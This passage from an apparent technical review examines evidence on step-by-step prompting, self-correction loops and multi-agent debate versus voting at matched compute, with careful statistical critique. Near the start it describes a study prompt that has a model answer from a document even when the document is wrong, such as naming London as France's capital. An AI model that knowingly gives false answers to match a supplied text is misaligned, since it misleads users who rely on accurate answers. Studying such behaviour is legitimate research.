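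The prompt asks for a short analysis of any mismatch between the question and the document, and then for a response that follows the document even where it is wrong. In one of its worked examples, the document states that the capital of France is London, and the model answers London. Yaron and colleagues used the first 100 public questions:

| Model | Without prompt (%) | With prompt (%) | Gain (points) | Rough 95% margin |
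|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 85.3 | +11.8 | ±11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 93.3 | +5.0 | ±8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.6 | ±11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.3 | ±12 |

The margins in the last column are rough estimates that treat each score as a share of 100 right-or-wrong answers and the two runs as independent. They are probably too wide, since both runs used the same questions and the judges can give partial credit. If the two runs correlate at 0.5, the margins shrink by about 30%. GPT-4o's gain is then clearly above zero, but the other three changes are still compatible with no effect. The 12-point difference between the largest gain (GPT-4o) and the smallest (Claude 3.7) has a margin of about ±16, or ±12 with the same correction, so the evidence that the prompt helped GPT-4o more is borderline.

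Yaron and colleagues fairly label these results exploratory, but elsewhere they call the gains on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 significant at p < 0.001. This is hard to believe for Claude, whose 2.6-point gain amounts to eight verdicts out of 300. Even if all eight favored the prompt and came from different questions, chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 128 tries (p ≈ 0.008).

GPT-4o's baseline of 73.5% is also doubtful. A single run with three verdicts on each of 100 questions can give 73.3% or 73.7%, but not 73.5%. That figure matches GPT-4o's score on a separate run of 500 questions. The paper states that it belongs to the first 100 questions, so it might be an average of several runs. But an earlier run on those questions, with older judges, gave 78%, and the gain over that baseline would be only 7.3 points.

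The prompt also wasn't the same for every model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three worked examples, and the other models got one. Three of the four models in the table were also on the panel of judges. The result for GPT-4o mini shows that small samples can mislead, since the prompt appeared to raise its score by 10 points after 50 questions and lower it by 5 points after 100.

The paper's firmest evidence comes from a much smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which Yaron and colleagues tested on 500 questions. The prompt alone added 3.5 points, which was not significant. Further training on customer-service conversations in which models had used this style of reasoning added nothing by itself. The prompt and the training together added 17.7 points. This direct measurement of the interaction suggests that a prompt can fail because the model hasn't learned to carry it out.

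### Asking for steps from models that already reason

Since 2024, companies have trained many models to work through a problem at length before they answer, so asking them to think step by step might be redundant. Preet and colleagues tested this with eight prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, using the same grading procedure throughout. They used the published wording of each prompt and did not tune it for any model.

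On eight models that did no separate reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning beat a direct request for the answer by 3.9 to 4.7 points on average. The elaborate prompts, which called for a plan or practice questions, did not measurably outperform a simple request for steps. On four open-weight models that already reasoned, none of the five helped. The simple request changed their average score by −0.14 points, and its p-value implies a margin of about ±0.9, which rules out an average gain of one point on these questions. One prompt, which had the model write a background document and then answer from it, clearly harmed the reasoning models' performance, lowering their scores by 2.95 points.

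For comparison, turning on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even this setting, which the companies designed to improve performance, helped GPT-5.4 about six times as much.

Pushkin and colleagues found a similar pattern among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 67.3% to 81.4%, but it added only 2.3 points each for Qwen2.5 and Mathstral, a model that Mistral trained for mathematics. Worked examples from the benchmark raised Llama's score by as much as 13 points and lowered Mathstral's by at least 9.6. Pushkin and colleagues think examples can hurt a model that already reasons well because it has to imitate somebody else's style as well as solve the problem.

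It would be too simple to conclude that newer models need less prompting. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families on 195 Python functions, using three runs of each prompt. Averaging their counts gives the following changes in the number of functions that passed the tests:

| Model | Plain request | Two worked examples | Step by step | Steps, with right and wrong examples |
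|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

No prompt raised scores on all six models or lowered them on all six. Two worked examples helped GPT-4o less than its predecessor, as one would expect if newer models need less guidance, but they helped the newer Qwen model more than the older one. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt prompts to each model family and generation. However, many of these differences amount to only a few functions, and the study reports no significance tests. Mistral Large is also many times the size of Mistral 7B, so differences between those two could reflect size as well as age.

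The most recent evidence on commercial models comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over several calls, the models planned up to five simulated chemistry experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms was at work. On nine models, the researchers compared a prompt that gave only general goals with one that spelled out four reasoning steps. The explicit prompt raised judges' marks on all nine for one of those steps, predicting what each mechanism would do. The comparison did not establish any gain in finding the right mechanism.

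### How far prompt-only gains transfer

The plain request for steps comes closest to the "same sign" grade, but only among models that don't already reason, and even there the gain holds only on average. In Preet and colleagues' study, the request raised scores in 59 of 80 pairings of a model with a set of questions and lowered them in 18. On Rudyk and colleagues' coding tasks, it seems to have helped one model in six. Rule lists and worked examples don't meet that grade because they helped some models and hurt others.

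The same sentence adds 14 points to Llama's score and 2 to Qwen's, so models can't be expected to gain by similar amounts. Their rankings can change too. Mathstral beat Llama by 16.5 points when given only the problem, but Llama beat Mathstral by 8 when the prompt included four worked examples and answers were read in the fairer way. *ReasonLab*'s published prompts worked without adjustment on models that did no reasoning of their own, but the gains were small.

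Preet and colleagues tested the commercial reasoning models, the ones most people would want to know about, with only the direct prompt, because they could not hold the companies' serving settings fixed while varying the technique. Their null result for open-weight reasoning models makes it unlikely that asking for steps would help the commercial models much, at least on multiple-choice questions. That result is much weaker evidence about proofs, where a prompt can also specify what counts as a finished answer.

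## When does revising an answer after feedback help?

Revising helps when it corrects more answers than it spoils. A model that reconsiders every answer risks spoiling the right ones, and a strong model has many of those to lose. Whether a refinement loop raises a score therefore depends partly on how good the model was to begin with, and heavily on where the feedback comes from.

### Where the feedback comes from

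Self-feedback, the model's own criticism of its answer, adds no new information to a refinement loop, but rereading a finished answer may help the model catch a mistake it missed while writing.

Tests and tools provide information from outside the model. If a program crashes or fails a test, something is wrong regardless of the model's confidence, and the error message often shows where to look. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

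With oracle feedback, which checks each answer against an answer key, revision stops at the first correct answer, so a later revision can't make it wrong. People who ask a model a new question usually have no answer key, so results with oracle feedback mostly show how much a perfect checker would help.

### The fix-and-harm model

Suppose a model currently gets a share *a* of the questions right. One round of revision spoils a share *h* of the right answers (the harm rate) and repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones (the fix rate). Then:

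next accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the losses equal the repairs, or ah = (1 − a)f, which happens at a = f/(f + h). With f = 0.20 and h = 0.05, this long-run level is 80%:

| Rounds of revision | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 87.5 |
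| 2 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 80.6 |

Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 80%, because f + h = 0.25. The same loop with the same rates therefore improves the weaker model and makes the stronger one worse. Someone who developed the loop on the weaker model and someone who tried it on the stronger one could both report their results honestly and disagree about whether it works.

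*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced these two rates under other names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula for many rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

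In this model, all wrong answers are equally easy to repair. In practice, a loop may fix the easy mistakes first, so *f* would fall and the gains would end sooner than the formula predicts. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Open-ended answers improved quickly, but then more and more right answers turned wrong, while wrong multiple-choice answers seldom changed.

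A round of revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate f is greater than h × a/(1 − a), where h is the harm rate and a is the accuracy before revision. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The fix rate must be more than three times the harm rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. A model at 95% accuracy that spoils more than 5.3% of its right answers becomes less accurate even if it fixes every mistake.

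*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how the gain from revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 percentage points and the 70B model lost 1.1, because their initial accuracies were 17.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

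The rates also change with the instructions and the rest of the prompt. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least damage, and forceful requests to switch answers added more harm than repair. Reitich started with 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. A revision step broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. A harm rate measured in one scaffold may therefore poorly predict the same model's rate in another.

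### Self-Refine and the dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) popularized self-feedback, with reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points across a range of tasks. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the evidence for self-correction came from favorable experimental designs.

Their main target was the answer key. In some earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, the program used the true answer to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without it, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The scores are in per cent:

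| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with oracle feedback | Revised twice, with self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Even the gains with the key may not show much reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five answer options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would raise GPT-3.5's 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached. The same program would raise GPT-4's 82% to 91%, well above GPT-4's actual score.

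Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The evidence is less decisive for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, because they tested GPT-4 on only 200 of the GSM8K problems. After one round of self-feedback, its number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich notes that the model could have made anywhere from eight right answers wrong while correcting none, to 17 wrong while correcting nine. Chance could easily explain theَ second pattern but would hardly ever produce the first. GPT-4 also had little room to improve, because only nine of its original answers were wrong.

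Their other objection was that, on one *Self-Refine* task, the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt had. The model had to write a text using a list of given concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8 and refinement lowered that to 75.1, so the original refinement had mostly been making up for a poor first prompt.

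Zhang's 25.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is suspect for the same reason. Even after revision, the model scored just 43.0%, whereas Pushkin and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same model on the same benchmark when they gave it only the problem. The starting score of 17.4% suggests that the first call left too little room for reasoning or produced answers the grading program could not read.

### What has changed since 2023

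The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction worked when models had large-scale training for it or reliable outside feedback. It found no study in which prompting alone had produced useful self-feedback on general tasks. Researchers now train models to check and correct themselves, as with DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer.

Some of Zhang's results look better than anything Huang and colleagues saw. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 corrected 48% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed only 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 6.5 points from nearly 80%. According to a secondhand summary, ScienceToStartup's *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 changed only about 0.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and gained 0.6 points, while the score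 of OpenAI's o4-mini did not change. If those figures are right, self-feedback now does almost no harm in some commercial models, but it doesn't improve their accuracy much.

One possible reason is that stronger models' mistakes are harder to repair, which *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls the Error Depth Hypothesis. If it is true, the fix rate falls as accuracy rises, even though a more accurate model needs a higher fix rate to break even.

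Models are still weak at judging their own answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that decided for themselves what to revise broke more answers than they fixed. Changing how they checked their answers reduced either missed errors or false alarms, but increased the other. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark combinations. Huang and colleagues' claim that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning is too strong for today's models, but adding a round of self-feedback to an untested open-weight model still has only about an even chance of improving its accuracy.

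Zhang also tried to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers predicted to benefit raised it to 86.0%. But for a Qwen coding model on questions about cause and correlation, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, compared with 83.7% for revising every answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

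### Twelve turns of "improve it"

Everyday users often just ask for a better answer, without giving a critique or test result. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, studied the effects of such requests over 12 turns, on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, coding and difficult mathematics. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The vague requests were to improve the answer, make it better or refine it. The specific ones named a goal, such as faster code, a more practical idea or more detail in each step of a solution.

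After the first turn, the model received only its previous answer and the instruction, without the task. This made refinement harder, so the study's results are a poor guide to loops that repeat the problem each time, as Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline does.

Specific requests improved the quality they named, sometimes at the expense of others. When repeatedly told to be more novel, Claude turned a plan for swarms of ocean sensors into a description of the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. By the third turn, another model's ratings of the idea had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10 for originality and fallen from 5 to 1 for feasibility.

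In coding, the stronger models did best on their first attempt. Claude initially passed the tests on as many as 90% of the problems, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague requests, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Some of the drop in pass rates must come from hiding the task, since a model can't keep to requirements it is no longer shown.

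In mathematics, by contrast, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, averaged over the five instructions, and most new correct solutions appeared in the last five turns. Asking for more detail worked far better than asking for a different method. When asked for more detail, Claude finished at 76% and Llama at 82%. Llama's result is hard to believe. Its first-turn average was 6.9%, and a small model is unlikely to have overtaken Claude on hard competition problems by elaborating on answers without seeing the questions. A Gemini model graded the answers with access to the reference solution and all 12 attempts, so lenient grading may explain part of the rise.

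One of Claude's runs shows why it matters when revision stops. The problem asked from which number onward a certain property holds, and the right answer was 14. Given the vague request to improve its answer, Claude was wrong in turns 1 and 2, right in turns 3 to 6, and wrong again in turns 7 to 12. The loop provided no signal to stop while the answer was right.

### Six models with and without the answer key

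The most direct evidence on newer commercial models comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six models used the same simple scaffold, in which they alternated between reasoning and acting, with tools where the benchmark allowed them. A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary.

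The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the scaffold prompted it either to refine the answer or to try something substantially different, so the gains include those from fresh attempts as well as revisions. A run ended early if another model judged three or more submissions in a row equivalent. Each model ran every task ten times, five without feedback and five with oracle feedback. Without feedback, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". With oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one.

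The five benchmarks were:

- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't find the answer by elimination.
- FrontierMath, which has very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.
- SWE-Bench Pro, which has real software engineering tasks.
- TerminalBench, which has tasks at a computer's command line.
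- HealthBench Hard, which has medical conversations and marks replies against physicians' criteria. Its oracle feedback was a score. For the comparison below, a reply counted as a success if it beat the median score.

The gains below are in percentage points, measured from the first submission and averaged over the six models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
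|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Oracle feedback helped by far the most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it roughly doubled the score, from about 24% to 50%. It also significantly raised the share of runs that eventually succeeded on SWE-Bench Pro, though by much less. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect on eventual success. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence either way, because there were only 12 problems, worth 8.3 points each, and the average gain from repeated submission was less than one problem.

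The results probably differ because "no feedback" meant different things on different benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the model could run code and see the results before submitting, so it had some outside feedback in both conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam it had no tools, and the oracle was its only source of new information. It had no tools on HealthBench either, but there the oracle gave only a total score, which didn't show which of the physicians' criteria the reply had missed.

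Oracle feedback removes harm completely (h = 0), so the fix-and-harm formula predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. Yang and colleagues saw this in their own experiments with an oracle, but on Humanity's Last Exam about half the runs never reached a right answer. Most of those runs ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer. For some questions, the fix rate is evidently close to zero, and more rounds don't help.

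### Any correct answer, or the last one?

McFadyen and colleagues' main scores are cumulative, meaning a run counts as solved if any submission was correct. Claude's run on the problem whose answer is 14 would count as solved, even though it ended with six wrong answers in a row. Cumulative scoring makes no difference with oracle feedback on the benchmarks marked right or wrong, because the run stops at the first right answer. Without feedback it matters a great deal, because a cumulative score can't fall and so in effect sets the harm rate to zero.

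The 9.3 points that models gained on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback are therefore the most that revision could give a user who receives only the final answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by scoring a single submission from each no-feedback run. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. When only the last submission counted, SWE-Bench Pro lost nothing, because models that found a correct solution kept it. The paper gives no figures for the drops, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the other benchmarks would remain. In a small pilot, having a model pick the best submission from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

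Cumulative scoring also makes it easy to overstate transfer. McFadyen and colleagues properly tested untuned use by applying one scaffold without adjusting it for each model. But cumulative scores cannot fall, so no model can show a loss and the "same sign" grade is almost guaranteed.

### Do newer models gain less?

Newer models may gain less from revising their answers because they get more right the first time and have fewer mistakes left to repair. McFadyen and colleagues tested this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is +1 if every newer model gains more than every older one and −1 if every newer model gains less. For gains without feedback, τ was −0.47 on Humanity's Last Exam, −0.28 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, +0.07 on SWE-Bench Pro and +0.33 on HealthBench. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation as strong as −0.47 about a quarter of the time, so that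 result is at most a hint that newer models gain less. With oracle feedback, the correlation on Humanity's Last Exam was close to zero (−0.07).

The clearest evidence of change is on SWE-Bench Pro, where the advantage of oracle feedback over no feedback was significantly smaller for newer models. These models may have become better at telling from their own tests whether a solution works.

Newer models got more out of large budgets overall. On every benchmark, they solved a larger share of the tasks in at least two runs, and on all but HealthBench they solved those tasks more reliably. Raising the budget from the usual published limit to the full amount added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but less than 1.5 points on the other three. Claims about underlying capability are therefore harder to support when they rest on a single budget.

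Several short, separate runs can also solve more tasks than one long run of revisions. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole token budget with ten separate runs that had a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any run found the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 60.6% and the single long run 41.7%. The advantage of short runs was even larger on HealthBench, but under three points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on FrontierMath, although with 12 problems that could easily be chance.

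## Do several agents checking each other beat one agent with the same compute?

Several agents checking each other usually don't beat one agent with the same compute, at least when every agent sees the same information. A team can beat a single quick answer, but much of that advantage disappears once the single model gets as many tries as the team. Teams look best on tasks that divide into separate lines of work, but the largest study of such tasks did not fully equalize the compute.

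### Four ways to organize a team

An agent here is one model call, or a series of calls, with its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. Most teams follow one of four designs:

1. Independent answers with a vote. Several agents, usually copies of one model, solve the problem without seeing one another's work, and the program returns the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. The copies differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.
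2. Debate. The agents first answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and writes a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the answer that most of them give.
3. Solver and critic. One agent revises its solution after another has looked for mistakes, as in Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline.
4. Planner, worker and rater. A planner divides the task into steps, workers carry them out, and a rater scores the results or merges them into one answer.

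*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second design. The task is to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT answered 225 and another answered 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 one round later.

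### What votes and extra tries achieve on their own

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. The accuracy of a vote among copies of one model usually falls somewhere in between, because the copies share misconceptions.

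Voting can also make things worse. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. As Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, point out, adding voters pushes the result on each question towards certainty, right if the chance of a correct answer is above 50% and wrong if it is below. Imagine a benchmark where a model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Single answers average 60%, but a vote over very many answers scores 50%. (This assumes the wrong votes all agree. If they scatter, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.)

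Best-of-n sampling helps only if a correct answer can be recognized among the n tries. If each try is right 20% of the time, eight independent tries will include at least one correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Picking one of the eight at random is still right only 20% of the time. A verifier that finds the correct answer in half the cases where there is one would score about 42%.

### Debate against a vote of the same size

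Any team makes many calls, so it benefits from extra tries even if the agents' discussion is worthless. Du and colleagues compared debate with three simpler methods on ChatGPT. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One answer, then self-criticism | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Vote over three answers | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate, three agents, two rounds | 81.8 | 85.0 |

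Debate scored highest on both tasks. Its 4-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but its 13-point lead on arithmetic is harder to attribute to chance. Du and colleagues also found problems where every agent was wrong at first and the debate still reached the right answer, which a vote over the first answers could not do.

The vote used less compute than the debate, though. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how many separate answers use as many tokens as one debate. For K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number is KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r. The variable r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call, and the question takes up the rest. If the question and the answer are equally long, a debate among three agents over two rounds uses as many tokens as nine separate answers,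 so a vote over three answers is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues made this objection in 2023. When they gave the vote as many responses as the debate, the debate did significantly worse. They concluded that debate mostly makes answers consistent, as a vote does, and that its gains were not evidence of self-correction.

Wang and colleagues extended the argument to reasoning methods in general. They allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 answers, debate used six agents for three rounds, and Reflexion used ten attempts with nine reflections between them. With the same budget, voting generally did best on four of five question sets and matched the other methods on the fifth. The first six calls of debate are the same as six calls of voting, so the two methods score the same up to that point. Debate fell behind only when the agents began to read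 one another's answers.

One method in the study, Tree of Thoughts, did beat voting. It has the model propose several partial solutions and judge which ones to continue. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, it won by a large margin with GPT-4, even after accounting for the compute it used. With GPT-3.5, it lost to voting by a considerable margin. So even with compute matched, whether the method beats voting depends on the model.

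A comparison can be fair without exactly equal compute. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a baseline that used less compute than a team of agents can show that the team gained nothing, if it scores at least as well. To show that coordination helped, the team must beat a baseline that used at least as much compute as it did. The audit in *PACE* applies this rule to nine published studies, five of which compare teams with both a single answer and several sampled answers. In those five, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against several sampled answers. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to have been chance.

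The clearest case comes from Choi and colleagues (2025), who tested 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer averaged 67.0%, and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A vote over the same agents' first answers, written before the debate, averaged 74.7%, about 3 points higher than the debate.

In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than sampled or resource-matched baselines. The ninth favored teams by 2 points, on only two configurations. We can't infer from this how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were skeptical audits. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting on open-weight models, with many wins and losses that cancel out.

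Plain sampling transfers much better than debate. It beat a single answer in 64 of the 72 cases that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, by an average of 3.6 points. This result comes close to earning the "same sign" grade.

### Why reading other agents' answers can hurt

Voting works best when agents' errors are independent, and debate makes them less independent. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of answers fell steadily as the debate went on. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied teams of ten copies of small open-weight models. Agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the final vote discarded correct answers that some agent had already produced, losing up to 32.3 points of accuracy. Letting each agent correct its own work alone gave better accuracy for the cost.

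Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows the same pattern. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference could be due to chance, but debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 3.5 points. All five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

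Discussion helps more when the agents hold different evidence. In another of these experiments, each agent saw only some of the facts about four candidates, and the facts they all shared favored the wrong one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with almost the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%, so putting the evidence in one prompt would have been far better than debate.

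### Teams on longer tasks

Most of the studies above used questions that a model can answer without acting on anything. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks that take many steps and tools. The expanded version of the study covers 260 configurations, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compares one agent with four kinds of team:

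- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

The table gives average success rates in per cent for one agent and two of the teams. The rounded figures are calculated from relative changes.

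| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
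| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Debate did somewhat better than one agent on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average relative change was −0.3%, but individual results included an 81% improvement and a 70% decline.

The records of individual runs suggest why. In the finance tasks, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the blocks, and craft. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

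Whether teams beat one agent depended more on the type of task than on the company. On Finance Agent, centralized teams raised Google's models from 28.0% to 74.0%, Anthropic's from 28.0% to 63.6%, and OpenAI's from 46.5% to 79.0%. On PlanCraft, even the best teams did worse than one agent in all three families. The size of the gain or loss varied by company. The finance figures need some caution because the team scores are probably not plain averages for each family. The three scores average 72%, but the paper's overall mean for centralized teams is 63.1%.

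Kim and colleagues say they matched the compute, but a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the debate settings allow 27 (three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds). Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than one agent. These extra turns make the teams' losses on PlanCraft more convincing, but their gains in finance harder to interpret. The study also had no voting baseline, because the independent team only joined its answers together.

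The study's best-known claim is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004, but that value is for a different term in their equation, which shows only that teams score higher where single agents score higher. The term that tests whether extra agents help less when a single agent is already strong has p = 0.105 after accounting for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The threshold may be a reasonable rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

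They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. A centralized team raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. With 100 tasks, only the Gemini 3.0 Flash gain exceeds its margin of error, and only narrowly. The hybrid team was not the best for any of the three models, although the equation had predicted it would be best for all of them.

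### A later test with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the compute more tightly. They gave a single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens (the text a model writes while working on a problem) and divided each team's limit among its members. On questions that required combining several facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every limit above 100 tokens. Averaged over four models and two question sets, the single agent scored 41.8% with 1,000 tokens and debate scored 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, their scores were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.0%.

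The averages conceal differences between models. These are the scores on MuSiQue, the harder set, with a limit of 5,000 tokens:

| Model | One agent | One agent, told to analyze the question first | Debate | Planner with workers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
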